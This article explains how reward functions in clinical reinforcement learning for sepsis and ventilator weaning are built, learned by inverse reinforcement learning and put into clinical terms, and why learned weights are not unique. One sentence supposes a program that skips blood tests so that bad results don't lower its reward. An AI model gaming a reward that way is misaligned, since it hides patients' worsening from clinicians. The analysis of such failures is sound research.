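# Explaining learned reward functions and deep patient representations in clinical terms

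## Background: patient states, rewards and what counts as a clinical explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that maximizes its total reward, a numerical score. Researchers have applied it to hospital records, mostly from intensive care, to look for better ways of dosing drugs or timing treatments. The field is young. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug dosing. In much of this work, the program learns from records of past hospital stays without treating anyone, and the reward is its only measure of which courses went well.

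To know what such a program optimises, a doctor therefore has to look at the reward. Sometimes a researcher has written it by hand in one line, but when a neural network computes it, nobody can tell what it rewards simply by reading the network. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, count the opacity of many reinforcement learning models among the considerable barriers to clinical use. A clinical explanation would restate the reward in quantities that doctors already chart, such as blood pressure, lactate or organ failure.

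### A septic patient as a sequence of decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that follows an infection. Doctors grade it with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24. Under *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, a patient with a confirmed or suspected infection has sepsis when the score rises acutely by 2 points or more. In septic shock, the most severe form, the patient needs vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to hold a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg, and blood lactate stays above 2 mmol/L despite adequate fluids. Lactate tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen.

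Take an invented patient, a man of 66 who arrives in intensive care with pneumonia. Norepinephrine, in the last column, is a vasopressor.

| Hour | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | SOFA | Treatment over the next four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 3.0 | 6 | 1.5 litres of fluid, low-dose norepinephrine |
| 4 | 66 | 4.0 | 8 | 1 litre of fluid, same norepinephrine |
| 8 | 70 | 3.0 | 8 | little fluid, same norepinephrine |
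| 12 | 74 | 2.5 | 7 | no fluid, less norepinephrine |

Each row holds a state and an action. The *state* is the set of numbers that describe the patient at that time step. Three numbers are far too few for real use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) uses 48 for every four-hour window, including age, laboratory values, vital signs, urine and other fluid output, and the SOFA score. The data come from 17,898 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. Each patient's records run from up to 24 hours before the diagnosis to 48 hours after the onset.

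The *action* is the treatment. Raghu and colleagues included only intravenous fluids and vasopressors, not antibiotics or ventilator settings. They divided each treatment into five levels, no dose and four dose bands, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions per window. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. Liu and colleagues compare a policy to a clinical protocol that can take more of the individual patient's details into account. They compare the probability of moving between states to a prognosis.

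After each step the program receives a reward $r_t$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards from the present step to the last step $T$:

$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) reports that Komorowski and colleagues set it to 0.99 in a 2018 sepsis model. At that setting, a reward of 15 that arrives 17 windows from now, at the end of a 72-hour record, adds about 12.6 to the present return. Penalties are discounted at the same rate, so a late death lowers the return nearly as much as an early one.

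### Why survival alone gives little guidance

The simplest reward, called a terminal reward, is given only at the end of the stay. An earlier paper by Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), gave +15 if the patient survived, −15 if the patient died, and zero at every other step. Survival is hard to dispute as the purpose of medicine, and Riachi and colleagues consider such binary rewards simpler and less prone to misspecification than rewards that use clinical scores.

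A terminal reward carries little information. A 72-hour record contains up to 18 four-hour windows, and a single number is the only feedback on the decisions in all of them. Suppose the man with pneumonia dies on the third day. The −15 counts against the fluids at hour 0, which may have been right, as much as against whatever went wrong on day two. The program can identify which choice mattered only by comparing very many similar stays, and just 2,315 of the 17,898 patients in the MIMIC-III cohort died. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. Riachi and colleagues add that sparse rewards make off-policy evaluation noisier, where off-policy evaluation means estimating from old records how a policy that nobody has used would have performed. A survival reward also ignores secondary aims such as a shorter stay.

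Researchers add intermediate rewards, which score each step before the outcome is known. These give the program feedback every four hours. But someone must decide in advance what counts as getting better, and a program can satisfy that definition in ways its designers didn't intend. Riachi and colleagues give the example of a program that also chooses which tests to order. It might avoid regular blood tests because a test that reveals a worsening infection would lower its reward.

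### The hand-written SOFA-and-lactate reward

The standard example of an intermediate reward comes from the sepsis paper with the 48-number state. For each step from one window to the next, Raghu and colleagues compute

$$r = C_0\,\mathbb{1}(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}=\text{SOFA}_t>0)+C_1(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t)+C_2\tanh(\text{Lactate}_{t+1}-\text{Lactate}_t)$$

with $C_0=-0.025$, $C_1=-0.125$ and $C_2=-2$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the first term is a small deduction for a SOFA score that stays put above zero. The second term deducts 0.125 for every point that SOFA rises and adds the same for every point that it falls. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so a change in lactate can never move the reward by more than 2. At the last step the reward is +15 for a patient who survived the intensive care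 stay and −15 for one who did not. Raghu and colleagues chose the constants to keep the intermediate rewards from eclipsing that final one.

For the invented patient, with lactate in mmol/L, the two-point rise in SOFA at the first step subtracts 0.25 and the rise in lactate subtracts 1.52, so the reward is −1.77. Over the next four hours, SOFA stays at 8 and lactate drops by 1, which gives a reward of +1.50. The reward for the third step is +1.05.

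A lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward as much as a SOFA rise of about 12 points, half the entire scale, so for ordinary changes this "SOFA and lactate" reward is mostly a lactate reward. The tanh also means that lactate can return to its starting value and still add to the total reward. If it jumps by 4 in one window and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, the lactate terms add up to about +4.1 before discounting, over a quarter of the reward for survival. Riachi and colleagues note that this formula does not follow reward shaping, a known way of adding intermediate rewards without changing the best policy.

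Treatment itself can change a patient's SOFA score. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, point out that even a low dose of norepinephrine scores 3 points for the circulation. Low blood pressure without any drug scores 1. The two-point rise at hour 4 in the table can therefore come entirely from starting norepinephrine, and the reward drops by 0.25 while the man's blood pressure is improving. Treatment can also lower the score. For example, a platelet transfusion raises the platelet count whether or not the patient's own clotting has recovered.

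Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, recall that the SOFA score was designed to describe organ failure, not to predict death, although it later turned out to track mortality well. A revised version, SOFA-2, appeared in 2025 with new thresholds and a longer list of drugs and support devices. The two versions disagree about many patients, so an explanation that mentions "SOFA" has to specify the version. Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, used data from 134,528 Japanese intensive care admissions and matched patients who had the same SOFA-2 score. Among patients whose old score was at least 2 points higher than the new one, 9.0% died in intensive care, compared with 5.0% of those whose old score was at least 2 points lower.

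Despite this, the SOFA score is still in use. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces simulated patients built mainly from MIMIC-III and ranks treatment policies by the SOFA scores those patients reach.

### Where a learned reward comes from

Designers can learn the reward from data instead of choosing its terms and constants by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning uses clinicians' recorded actions to infer a reward function under which those decisions would be good ones. A second approach uses patient outcomes. For example, a model learns to predict death, and each step earns reward if the predicted risk falls. A third uses comparisons, in which a person or a fixed rule marks the better of two patient courses and a network learns to give that course the higher total reward.

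A reward learned from hospital records still reflects how that hospital usually treats its patients. Riachi and colleagues make this point about mortality predictors, which estimate risk under the care that the recorded patients received. That risk may differ under a new treatment policy.

### Four questions to put to an explanation

A clinical explanation must use **named clinical terms**. "Lactate rose by 1 mmol/L" meets this criterion, but "the eleventh number in the network's summary was high" does not, even if it is accurate.

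An explanation has fidelity if it matches what the model computes, and clinical wording does not guarantee this. Raghu and colleagues describe their reward as penalising high SOFA scores as well as increases. Yet under the formula, a patient steady at SOFA 3 with lactate 1 mmol/L and a patient steady at SOFA 18 with lactate 9 mmol/L both receive −0.025 per window. A doctor who had read only the description would expect the second patient to lose far more. The description holds if "high" means "above zero", but few clinicians would call a SOFA score of 1 high. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), which reuses the reward, describes it as penalising high lactate values too. The formula includes only changes in lactate, so a steady lactate of 9 incurs no penalty.

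Both descriptions pass the first question but fail the second. Anyone can see the mismatch here because the formula has only three terms and is printed next to the description. When the reward is a network with thousands of weights, readers have no such formula to check, so someone has to measure the description's fidelity to the network.

An explanation should hold up when the model is retrained, because any single trained model is partly a product of chance. According to Riachi, Komorowski and colleagues grouped patient measurements into discrete states in 500 different ways, learned a policy for each, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. An explanation of that policy covers one model out of 500, and if the other 499 would have produced a different explanation, it is a poor guide to sepsis. The same concern applies if the explanation would change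 with a different sample of patients.

**Does it help a clinician judge or decide?** A list of 48 exact weights could meet the first three tests without helping a doctor decide whether to start norepinephrine. An explanation helps if clinicians who use it catch bad recommendations more often or make better decisions, and only a study with clinicians can establish that.

### Reward, state and policy need separate explanations

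People often speak of "explaining the model" when they could mean explaining the reward, the state or the policy. Each needs its own explanation. Explaining the reward means describing what training counted as good. Explaining the state means describing what information about the patient the program uses, and explaining the policy means describing why this patient gets this dose.

In the earlier of the two 2017 papers, the reward needs no explanation because it is based on whether the patient lived or died. But in one version of the system, Raghu and colleagues replaced the 47 measurements they then used with the output of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a list of numbers into a code from which it can rebuild the list. The entries in this code, called an embedding, have no clinical names. This version performed best in their evaluation, and they estimated that it could cut hospital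 mortality by up to 3.6% from a baseline of 13.7%. They made this off-policy estimate from old records, without a trial, and they warn in the later paper that such estimates may be unreliable.

The later paper defines both the reward and the state in named quantities, but its policy is opaque. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units estimates the return of each of the 25 actions, and the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate. For the sickest patients, the policy departed from what doctors had done and, according to Riachi and colleagues, recommended lower doses of fluids and vasopressors. A reader would not have expected this from the one-line reward. Raghu and colleagues attribute it to the small number of patients with SOFA above 15. Riachi and colleagues cite a fuller explanation from Gottesman and colleagues: nearly all severe patients in the records received aggressive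 treatment and many did badly, so the network was trained on low returns after high doses, with no untreated severe patients for comparison.

In that retelling, the low returns come from the penalty on high SOFA scores. But the formula has no penalty that grows with the level of SOFA, and the −15 for each death is a likelier cause. A loose description of the reward had become part of an explanation of the policy. The gap in the data exists whichever explanation is right, and Raghu and colleagues suggest not relying on their model for patients with high SOFA scores.

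## Rewards as weighted sums of clinical quantities, and why the weights are not unique

A learned reward is easiest to put into clinical terms when its designer has fixed the terms beforehand. The designer lists quantities that might matter, say lactate, blood pressure and hours on a ventilator, and a program learns how heavily each one counts:

$$R(s,a)=w_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$$

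Each $\phi_i$ is a named quantity, called a feature, and $w_i$ is its weight. The hand-written SOFA-and-lactate reward has the same form, except that its designers chose the weights themselves. Because the features are named, a doctor can read the weights as a list of priorities without further translation. But very different lists can produce identical treatment, and when they do, the records contain no evidence for one list over another.

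### How a program infers weights from treatment records

With the features fixed, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) only has to find the weights. A widely used method, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, works with *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that a policy $\pi$ can expect to accumulate:

$$\mu^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

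Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected return of a policy is just $w\cdot\mu^{\pi}$. The search then runs in a loop:

1. Guess a set of weights.
2. Find the policy with the highest return under those weights.
3. Compare that policy's feature expectations with the clinicians'.
4. Adjust the weights so that the clinicians' care scores better against the policies found so far, and return to step 2. Stop when the newest policy accumulates nearly the same features as the clinicians.

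Suppose the reward depends on two features, hours on a ventilator and reintubations (putting the breathing tube back after taking it out too early). The clinicians' patients average 60 hours and 0.1 reintubations. The first guess at the weights is −1 per hour and 0 per reintubation. The best policy under those weights takes patients off the ventilator quickly, and averages 10 hours and 0.6 reintubations. It scores −10 and the clinicians score −60, so these weights rate the clinicians as much worse than the policy. Adding a penalty of 200 per reintubation changes the scores to −130 for the policy and −80 for the clinicians. The program then finds the best policy under the new weights and compares its score with the clinicians' again.

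Step 3 is easy for a robot because the program can run each candidate policy and measure its feature expectations. It can't do this with patients, so it has to estimate them from records of care that followed a different policy. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) point out in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* that these estimates become badly biased when a candidate policy differs greatly from what the clinicians did. Their method failed to converge on sepsis records unless it started from a policy that already imitated the clinicians.

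### Seven weights for ventilator weaning and sedation

One of the first clinical applications concerned patients on mechanical ventilators. Long ventilation is expensive and brings complications, but a patient who comes off too early may need reintubation. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer how clinicians weigh these risks. They excluded patients who were ventilated for under 24 hours or not successfully discharged from the hospital. From the remaining MIMIC-III data, they used 707 admissions in which the patient received the sedative propofol, 566 for training and 141 for testing.

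The state contains 13 quantities, with missing readings filled in to give a value every ten minutes. At each step the policy decides whether the patient is on or off the ventilator and picks one of four propofol levels, for eight possible actions. The reward follows extubation guidelines at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania and has one part for vital signs, one for steps that end off the ventilator and one for steps that end on it. Seven weights that sum to 1 combine these parts.

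| Weight | What it applies to in the printed formula | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | Credit for breathing rate, heart rate and arterial pH within range | 0.26 |
| $C_2$ | Deduction when one of these changes by more than 20% in a step | 0.06 |
| $C_3$ | Credit for coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| $C_4$ | Credit for staying off | 0.12 |
| $C_5$ | Deduction, while off, for each of three oxygenation criteria out of range | 0.08 |
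| $C_6$ | Credit for staying on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| $C_7$ | Deduction for going back on | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues first tried Abbeel and Ng's method, and it did not converge. They blame features tied to the length of stay and the number of intubations, which also depend on bed shortages and on individual doctors' preferences. They switched to a Bayesian version, which assumes that clinicians usually pick actions with a high return but sometimes don't:

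$$P(a\mid s,w)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*_w(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*_w(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best policy for the weights $w$. The number $\alpha$ sets how reliable the clinicians are. When it is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best action. Multiplying the probabilities of all recorded decisions gives the likelihood of the records under $w$. Bayes' theorem combines this likelihood with a prior, here a uniform one, to give a posterior distribution over weights.

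The program explores the posterior by repeatedly proposing a neighbouring set of weights, training a policy for it and computing the likelihood. According to Riachi and colleagues, it always accepts a proposal that fits better and accepts a worse one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posteriors.

The learned policy agreed with the clinicians on 53.9% of joint decisions in the test set, 99.7% of ventilation decisions and 54.2% of sedation decisions. A comparison policy, to which Yu and colleagues gave equal weights of 1/7 without any fitting, did almost as well, at 53.5%, 99.6% and 53.9%. The high ventilation agreement is also weak evidence of a good policy, because ventilator status hardly ever changes between ten-minute steps, and a rule of leaving it unchanged would match the clinicians almost everywhere. Riachi and colleagues call for precision and recall instead, which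 would measure how well the policy catches the rare changes.

Three randomly drawn sets of weights did much worse, with overall agreement between 14.1% and 23.5%. So the weights matter, but the records don't distinguish the learned weights from equal ones, even though $C_6$ in one set is twice its value in the other and $C_7$ is one seventh.

Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clinicians pay more attention to physiological stability, such as heart rate and breathing rate, than to oxygenation. Part of their evidence is a ranking of the inputs by importance to the trained policy, with age, heart rate and breathing rate at the top. But the equal-weights policy has nearly the same ranking, even though nobody fitted its reward to the clinicians' decisions, so the ranking can't show what the clinicians' goals are.

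The weights are the other part of the evidence, and the sign of the largest one is uncertain. Yu and colleagues describe $C_6$ as the penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, which implies that clinicians want to get patients off it quickly. But $C_6$ has a plus sign in the printed formula, so a patient who stays on the ventilator receives a reward of 0.28 per step, more than twice the reward for staying off it. The plus sign may be a misprint, but readers can't tell from the paper which sign the program used.

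### Choosing the quantities with a tree, then weighting them

People chose the features in the ventilation study, but Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, let a program choose some of them. They used hourly records of 14,012 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 2,032 died, and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. A component they call a mini-tree first looks for the measurements that matter most for mortality. It picked the oxygen pressure in arterial blood (PaO2) and the prothrombin time, which is the number of seconds a blood sample takes to clot. An earlier poster by Yu, Ren and Liu (2019), *Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, reported the same two measurements.

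A measurement that predicts death isn't automatically a good target for treatment. PaO2 goes up when a nurse turns up the oxygen, whether or not the lungs have improved. Yu and Huang therefore combine the two measurements with quantities from existing sepsis definitions. Every reward they test is a weighted sum of changes from one hour to the next, each passed through the tanh function:

$$r=\sum_i W_i\tanh(S_i)$$

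The changes $S_i$ don't all point the same way:

| Quantity | How $S_i$ is computed | $S_i$ when the patient gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Quick SOFA (a three-item bedside score) | before minus after | negative |
| SOFA | before minus after | negative |
| Mean arterial pressure | after minus before | negative if the pressure falls too low |
| Lactate | after minus before | **positive** |
| PaO2 | after minus before | negative if oxygen falls too low |
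| Prothrombin time | after minus before | **positive** |

If lactate rises from 3 to 4 mmol/L, $S$ is +1 and tanh(1) is 0.76. With a weight of +0.5, the reward would increase by 0.38 as the patient deteriorates. To make clinical sense, the weights on lactate and prothrombin time must be negative, and the weight on SOFA should be positive. A reader who treats the size of each weight as its importance and overlooks the sign could get the meaning backwards. Yu and Huang print the formulas but not the final weights, and they don't state whether the program could make a weight negative, so readers can't check the signs from the article.

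The tanh causes a separate difficulty because the size at which it flattens a change depends on the units. A lactate change of 0.5 mmol/L gives 0.46 and a change of 2 gives 0.96, so the lactate term still distinguishes small changes from moderate ones. A blood pressure rise of 4 mmHg gives 0.999 and a rise of 20 gives 1.000, so the pressure term reflects little besides the direction of the change. The same is true of the PaO2 term. Yu and Huang describe no rescaling of the changes before the tanh. If they did rescale them, for instance by dividing each by its typical spread, the terms would behave differently and the same weights would have a different meaning.

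The best of the seven versions of the reward used blood pressure, lactate, PaO2 and prothrombin time. Its policy had an estimated mortality of 11.3%, against 14.5% for the clinicians. Leaving out PaO2 and prothrombin time raised the estimate from 11.3% to 17.2%, while adding the two SOFA scores to the best version raised it to 12.2%.

These figures come from off-policy evaluation, not from a trial. Yu and Huang estimated each policy's return, then read a mortality rate off a curve relating return to death in the historical data. Each return is in the units of its own reward, so the seven estimates are comparable only if Yu and Huang fitted a new curve for each reward, and they don't describe doing so. Their policies also gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians, so the estimates rely on data from care that was very different. *A reinforcement learning-guided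 interpretable method for postoperative sepsis prediction* (2026) repeats the claim that the policies were better than the clinicians' in its literature review without mentioning that it comes from retrospective estimates.

### Weights on predicted outcomes, and weights on a network's features

Doctors often justify a decision by what they expect to happen next. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, build the reward from such expectations. A separate model predicts, from the patient's history $h_t$, what each possible treatment would do to the next measurements. For a tumour with volume $U$ and side effects $Z$, the reward is

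$$R(h_t,a_t)=w_u\,\mathbb{E}\big[U_{t+1}[a_t]\mid h_t\big]+w_z\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z_{t+1}[a_t]\mid h_t\big]$$

where $U_{t+1}[a_t]$ means the volume that would follow if the doctor chose $a_t$. Both weights should be negative, since the ideal is no tumour and no side effects. Suppose treatment would lead to a volume of 4 and side effects of 3, while waiting would lead to 7 and 1. With weights of −0.7 and −0.3, treating scores −3.7 and waiting −5.2. Swap the weights and treating scores −3.3 against −2.8 for waiting. Judged by the next step alone, the first doctor treats and the second waits, and the weights put the difference in words a colleague would recognise: the first is more aggressive.

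Bica and colleagues use the weights to describe how doctors effectively behave, without assuming that doctors compute these quantities. The predictions depend on strong assumptions, above all that the records contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Because their predictor is a black box, a named term such as "expected tumour volume" is only as reliable as the network that predicts it.

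At the other extreme, Lee and colleagues have a network learn the features. They study vasopressor doses in 17,898 sepsis patients, describing the patient's state with 46 quantities and dividing doses into five levels. They first train a network to jointly predict which dose the clinician gave and how the patient's measurements then changed. Its hidden layers supply the features $\phi$. Another network, the *deep successor feature network*, estimates the feature expectations of each candidate policy from the records, and the loop described above adjusts the weights.

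The resulting policy picked the clinicians' dose level 79% of the time, against 20% for random choice. This agreement shows that the learned reward is compatible with the clinicians' choices, but not that it improves accuracy, since the imitation network that supplied the starting policy had already reached 80%. The reward is still a weighted sum, but its weights apply to hidden units that have no clinical names. To interpret it, Lee and colleagues plot the reward for a high dose and for no dose against blood pressure, heart rate and platelet count. The reward favours high doses when blood pressure is low, when heart rate is high and when platelet count is low. Clinical experts found these patterns sensible.

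Vasopressors don't treat a low platelet count, though. Patients in septic shock often have few platelets, so the pattern makes sense as a description of who gets vasopressors, but not as the doctors' reason for giving them.

### Two rewards, one treatment policy

In IRL, many rewards fit equally well even with unlimited records and perfectly consistent clinicians, which is a more basic problem than misleading correlations. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the clinicians'.

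Ng, Harada and Russell described a much larger family of equivalent rewards in 1999. Their theorem, as Riachi and colleagues present it, starts with any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each patient state. Add to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the term

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

and the best policy stays the same. Without knowledge of how patients move between states, this is also the only kind of addition that is guaranteed to have this property. It is the reward shaping that the SOFA-and-lactate reward fails to follow.

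The proof for one patient's course takes a single line. When the discounted terms are added up, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right approaches zero over a long course, and for courses that end, setting $\Phi$ to zero at the end removes it. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the patient's condition at the start. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking can't change.

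A simple example shows how this affects a clinical explanation. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is either low or normal. A vasopressor raises low pressure to normal, and without the drug low pressure stays low. Normal pressure stays normal with or without it. Reward A gives 1 for each step that begins with normal pressure and deducts 0.2 for each dose. Reward B is reward A plus the shaping term, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Phi$ equal to 10 for normal pressure and 0 for low pressure.

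| Step | Reward A | Shaping term | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, drug, becomes normal | −0.2 | +9 | 8.8 |
| Low pressure, no drug, stays low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal pressure, no drug, stays normal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Normal pressure, drug, stays normal | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |

Reward A describes a doctor who values every hour of normal blood pressure. Reward B describes one who places no value on normal pressure itself, only on the moment of rescue, which is worth 9 minus the penalty for using the drug. Both lead to the policy of giving the drug when pressure is low and stopping when it is normal. From low pressure, that policy earns 8.8 under either reward. From normal pressure, it earns 10 under A and 0 under B, and switching from A to B lowers the return of every other policy that starts there by exactly 10 as well.

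Setting $\Phi$ to 20 for normal pressure makes the reward for each step at normal pressure $-1$, which absurdly suggests that the doctor dislikes normal pressure. The policy still doesn't change. Letting the pressure drop and then restoring it would not increase the total reward, because the shaping term alone subtracts 20 when the pressure falls back to low.

More data would not distinguish A from B. The shaping term lowers $Q^*(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in a state, so it cancels between the numerator and denominator of the Bayesian formula above. Clinicians who sometimes err would make each error with the same probability under both rewards.

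This is more than a textbook curiosity, because the seven-weight ventilation reward contains the same freedom. Let $\Phi$ be some number $c$ when the patient is off the ventilator and 0 when the patient is on it. Coming off then earns an extra $\gamma c$, staying off loses $(1-\gamma)c$, and going back on loses $c$. These are the very events that $C_3$, $C_4$ and $C_7$ score. So one can replace

$$C_3\to C_3+\gamma c,\qquad C_4\to C_4-(1-\gamma)c,\qquad C_7\to C_7+c$$

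and get a reward with the same best policy, as long as the stay counts as open-ended, which is how Yu, Liu and Zhao define the return.

With $c=0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the published weights of 0.18, 0.12 and 0.02 become 0.63, 0.07 and 0.52. All remain between 0 and 1, the range from which the weights came, so a uniform prior also assigns the two sets equal density. Dividing all seven weights by their new total of 1.9, so that they sum to 1 again, gives the following.

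| Weight | Published | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ vital signs in range | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| $C_2$ sudden changes | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| $C_3$ coming off | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| $C_4$ staying off | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| $C_5$ poor oxygenation while off | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| $C_6$ staying on | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| $C_7$ going back on | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Keeping patients from going back on the ventilator is the doctors' lowest priority in the published list but their second-highest in the equivalent list. The published interpretation, that doctors give a low priority to everything except stable vital signs and time on the ventilator, therefore depends on which of the equivalent lists the search happened to find.

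### Units, companions and missing information

Shaping is the most troublesome source of ambiguity because it can rewrite the whole story. Several others are easier to see.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the best policy. In the Bayesian formula, doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$, so the formula cannot distinguish larger weights from more reliable clinicians. Researchers therefore fix the total, as Yu, Liu and Zhao do when they make the weights sum to 1. Only the ratios between weights are then meaningful, and they depend on units. A lactate value in mg/dL is about nine times the same value in mmol/L, so switching from mmol/L to mg/dL divides the weight by about nine without changing any treatment decision. Whether tumour volume outweighs side effects in the counterfactual reward likewise depends on how one measures them.

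A weight's effect depends on how many measurements its term adds up, as well as on their units. The $C_1$ term adds up three vital signs, each of which can change it by up to 1, so its weight of 0.26 can shift the reward by as much as 0.78. The $C_6$ term is either 0 or 1, so its similar weight of 0.28 can shift the reward by at most 0.28. $C_5$ also covers three measurements, so its weight of 0.08 can lower the reward by up to 0.24, twice what $C_4$ adds for staying off.

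Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which treatments it favors when no decision affects the number of steps, but it can change how the reward reads. In the ventilation reward as printed, the $C_1$ term gives each vital sign a score of about 1.5 when it is well inside its range and 0.5 when it is far outside, so a dangerously fast heart rate still earns a positive score. Subtracting 1 from each score would turn that 0.5 into a penalty of 0.5 without changing the preferences. If treatment can prolong or shorten the record, however, a constant can change them. For example, when the record stops at death, an extra +1 per step rewards staying alive, but also staying in intensive care.

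Correlated features also make the weights ambiguous. If two features always rise and fall by the same amount in the records, the data determine only the sum of their weights, so 0.5 and 0.5 fit as well as 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. Riachi and colleagues suspect that a similar overlap explains why equal weights did so well in the ventilator task. A failed extubation upsets the vital signs and leads to more hours on the ventilator, so several terms penalise the same event. The platelet pattern in the vasopressor study may have a similar cause, with low platelets acting as a proxy for shock.

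IRL treats clinicians' decisions as demonstrations of good care, although the research usually aims to find better care than clinicians give. Yu, Liu and Zhao split their test patients into an "expert" group, with a single intubation and successful breathing trials, and others whose breathing trials failed or who needed more than one intubation. The learned policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions in the expert group and 63.4% in the group with repeated intubations. The learned weights therefore fit the care that the researchers had labelled as mistaken better than the care they had labelled as expert. Training only on patients who did well would not easily solve this problem because, as Riachi and colleagues note, those patients tend to be less ill and the program would learn little about severe cases.

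Finally, doctors act on things that the data don't record. On a ward with few staff at night, for example, patients who are ready to come off the ventilator in the evening might stay on it until morning. If the program has no feature for staffing, it can account for doctors keeping these stable patients ventilated only by making ventilation look more desirable.

### Reporting a set of rewards

If the records support many sets of weights, researchers should report all of them. A Bayesian fit already describes them through its posterior distribution. Yu, Liu and Zhao give a single set of seven weights, but the same method could supply a range for each weight and show which weights trade off against each other. In the ventilation reward, $C_3$ and $C_7$ should rise and fall together over a wide range. The posterior can't remove the ambiguity, though, because when two rewards explain the records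 equally well, their relative probability depends only on the prior. Riachi and colleagues suggest also rejecting any weights whose best policy takes actions that clinicians rarely or never take, regardless of the policy's estimated return.

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, turn a similar idea into a formal test. They call a reward *admissible* if it passes two conditions. It must be consistent, meaning that its best policy earns a return within a set ratio of the clinicians' own return under that reward:

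$$\frac{w\cdot\mu_b}{1+\varepsilon}\;\le\; w\cdot\mu\;\le\;\frac{w\cdot\mu_b}{1-\varepsilon}$$

with $\mu_b$ for the clinicians' feature expectations and $\mu$ for the policy's. It must also be evaluable: the old records have to support a reasonably tight lower bound on the policy's return, no less than $(1-\Delta)$ times the estimate. Given a doctor's first proposal for the weights, their algorithm looks for the nearest admissible ones.

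They tried this on 6,883 ventilated patients from MIMIC-III, with penalties for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for reintubation, and for abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. The method changed the proposed weights from (1, 0, 0), which penalised only long ventilation, to (0.82, 0.13, 0.05). The effective sample size, roughly the number of patients whose recorded care resembles the proposed policy closely enough to inform the estimate, rose from 2.0 to 13.3, which is still too few to judge a policy with much confidence.

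Starting from a penalty on abnormal vital signs alone, the algorithm ended at (0.25, −0.06, 0.68), with an effective sample size of 119.1. So the procedure can return a reward dominated by time on the ventilator or one dominated by vital signs, depending on where the designer began. The −0.06 is a negative weight on a penalty, so each reintubation slightly increases this reward. The thresholds were also loose, since the $\varepsilon$ of 0.9 that Prasad and colleagues used allows the ratio between the two returns to lie anywhere from about 0.5 to 10. The printed formula for the duration penalty has a minimum where the description calls for a maximum. Taken literally, it gives credit during the first 48 hours and applies no penalty afterwards.

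A simulated HIV treatment allows a cleaner check because its true reward is known. It penalises the amount of virus, rewards the white blood cells that fight it and penalises drugs for their side effects. Prasad and colleagues tightened the thresholds until only three sets of weights remained. All three correctly had the largest weight on the white blood cells, but none had any weight on the drugs, and two had a positive weight on the virus. Admissibility is useful for its intended purpose of keeping a policy close to familiar care and making it possible to evaluate, but it doesn't recover what the clinician wanted.

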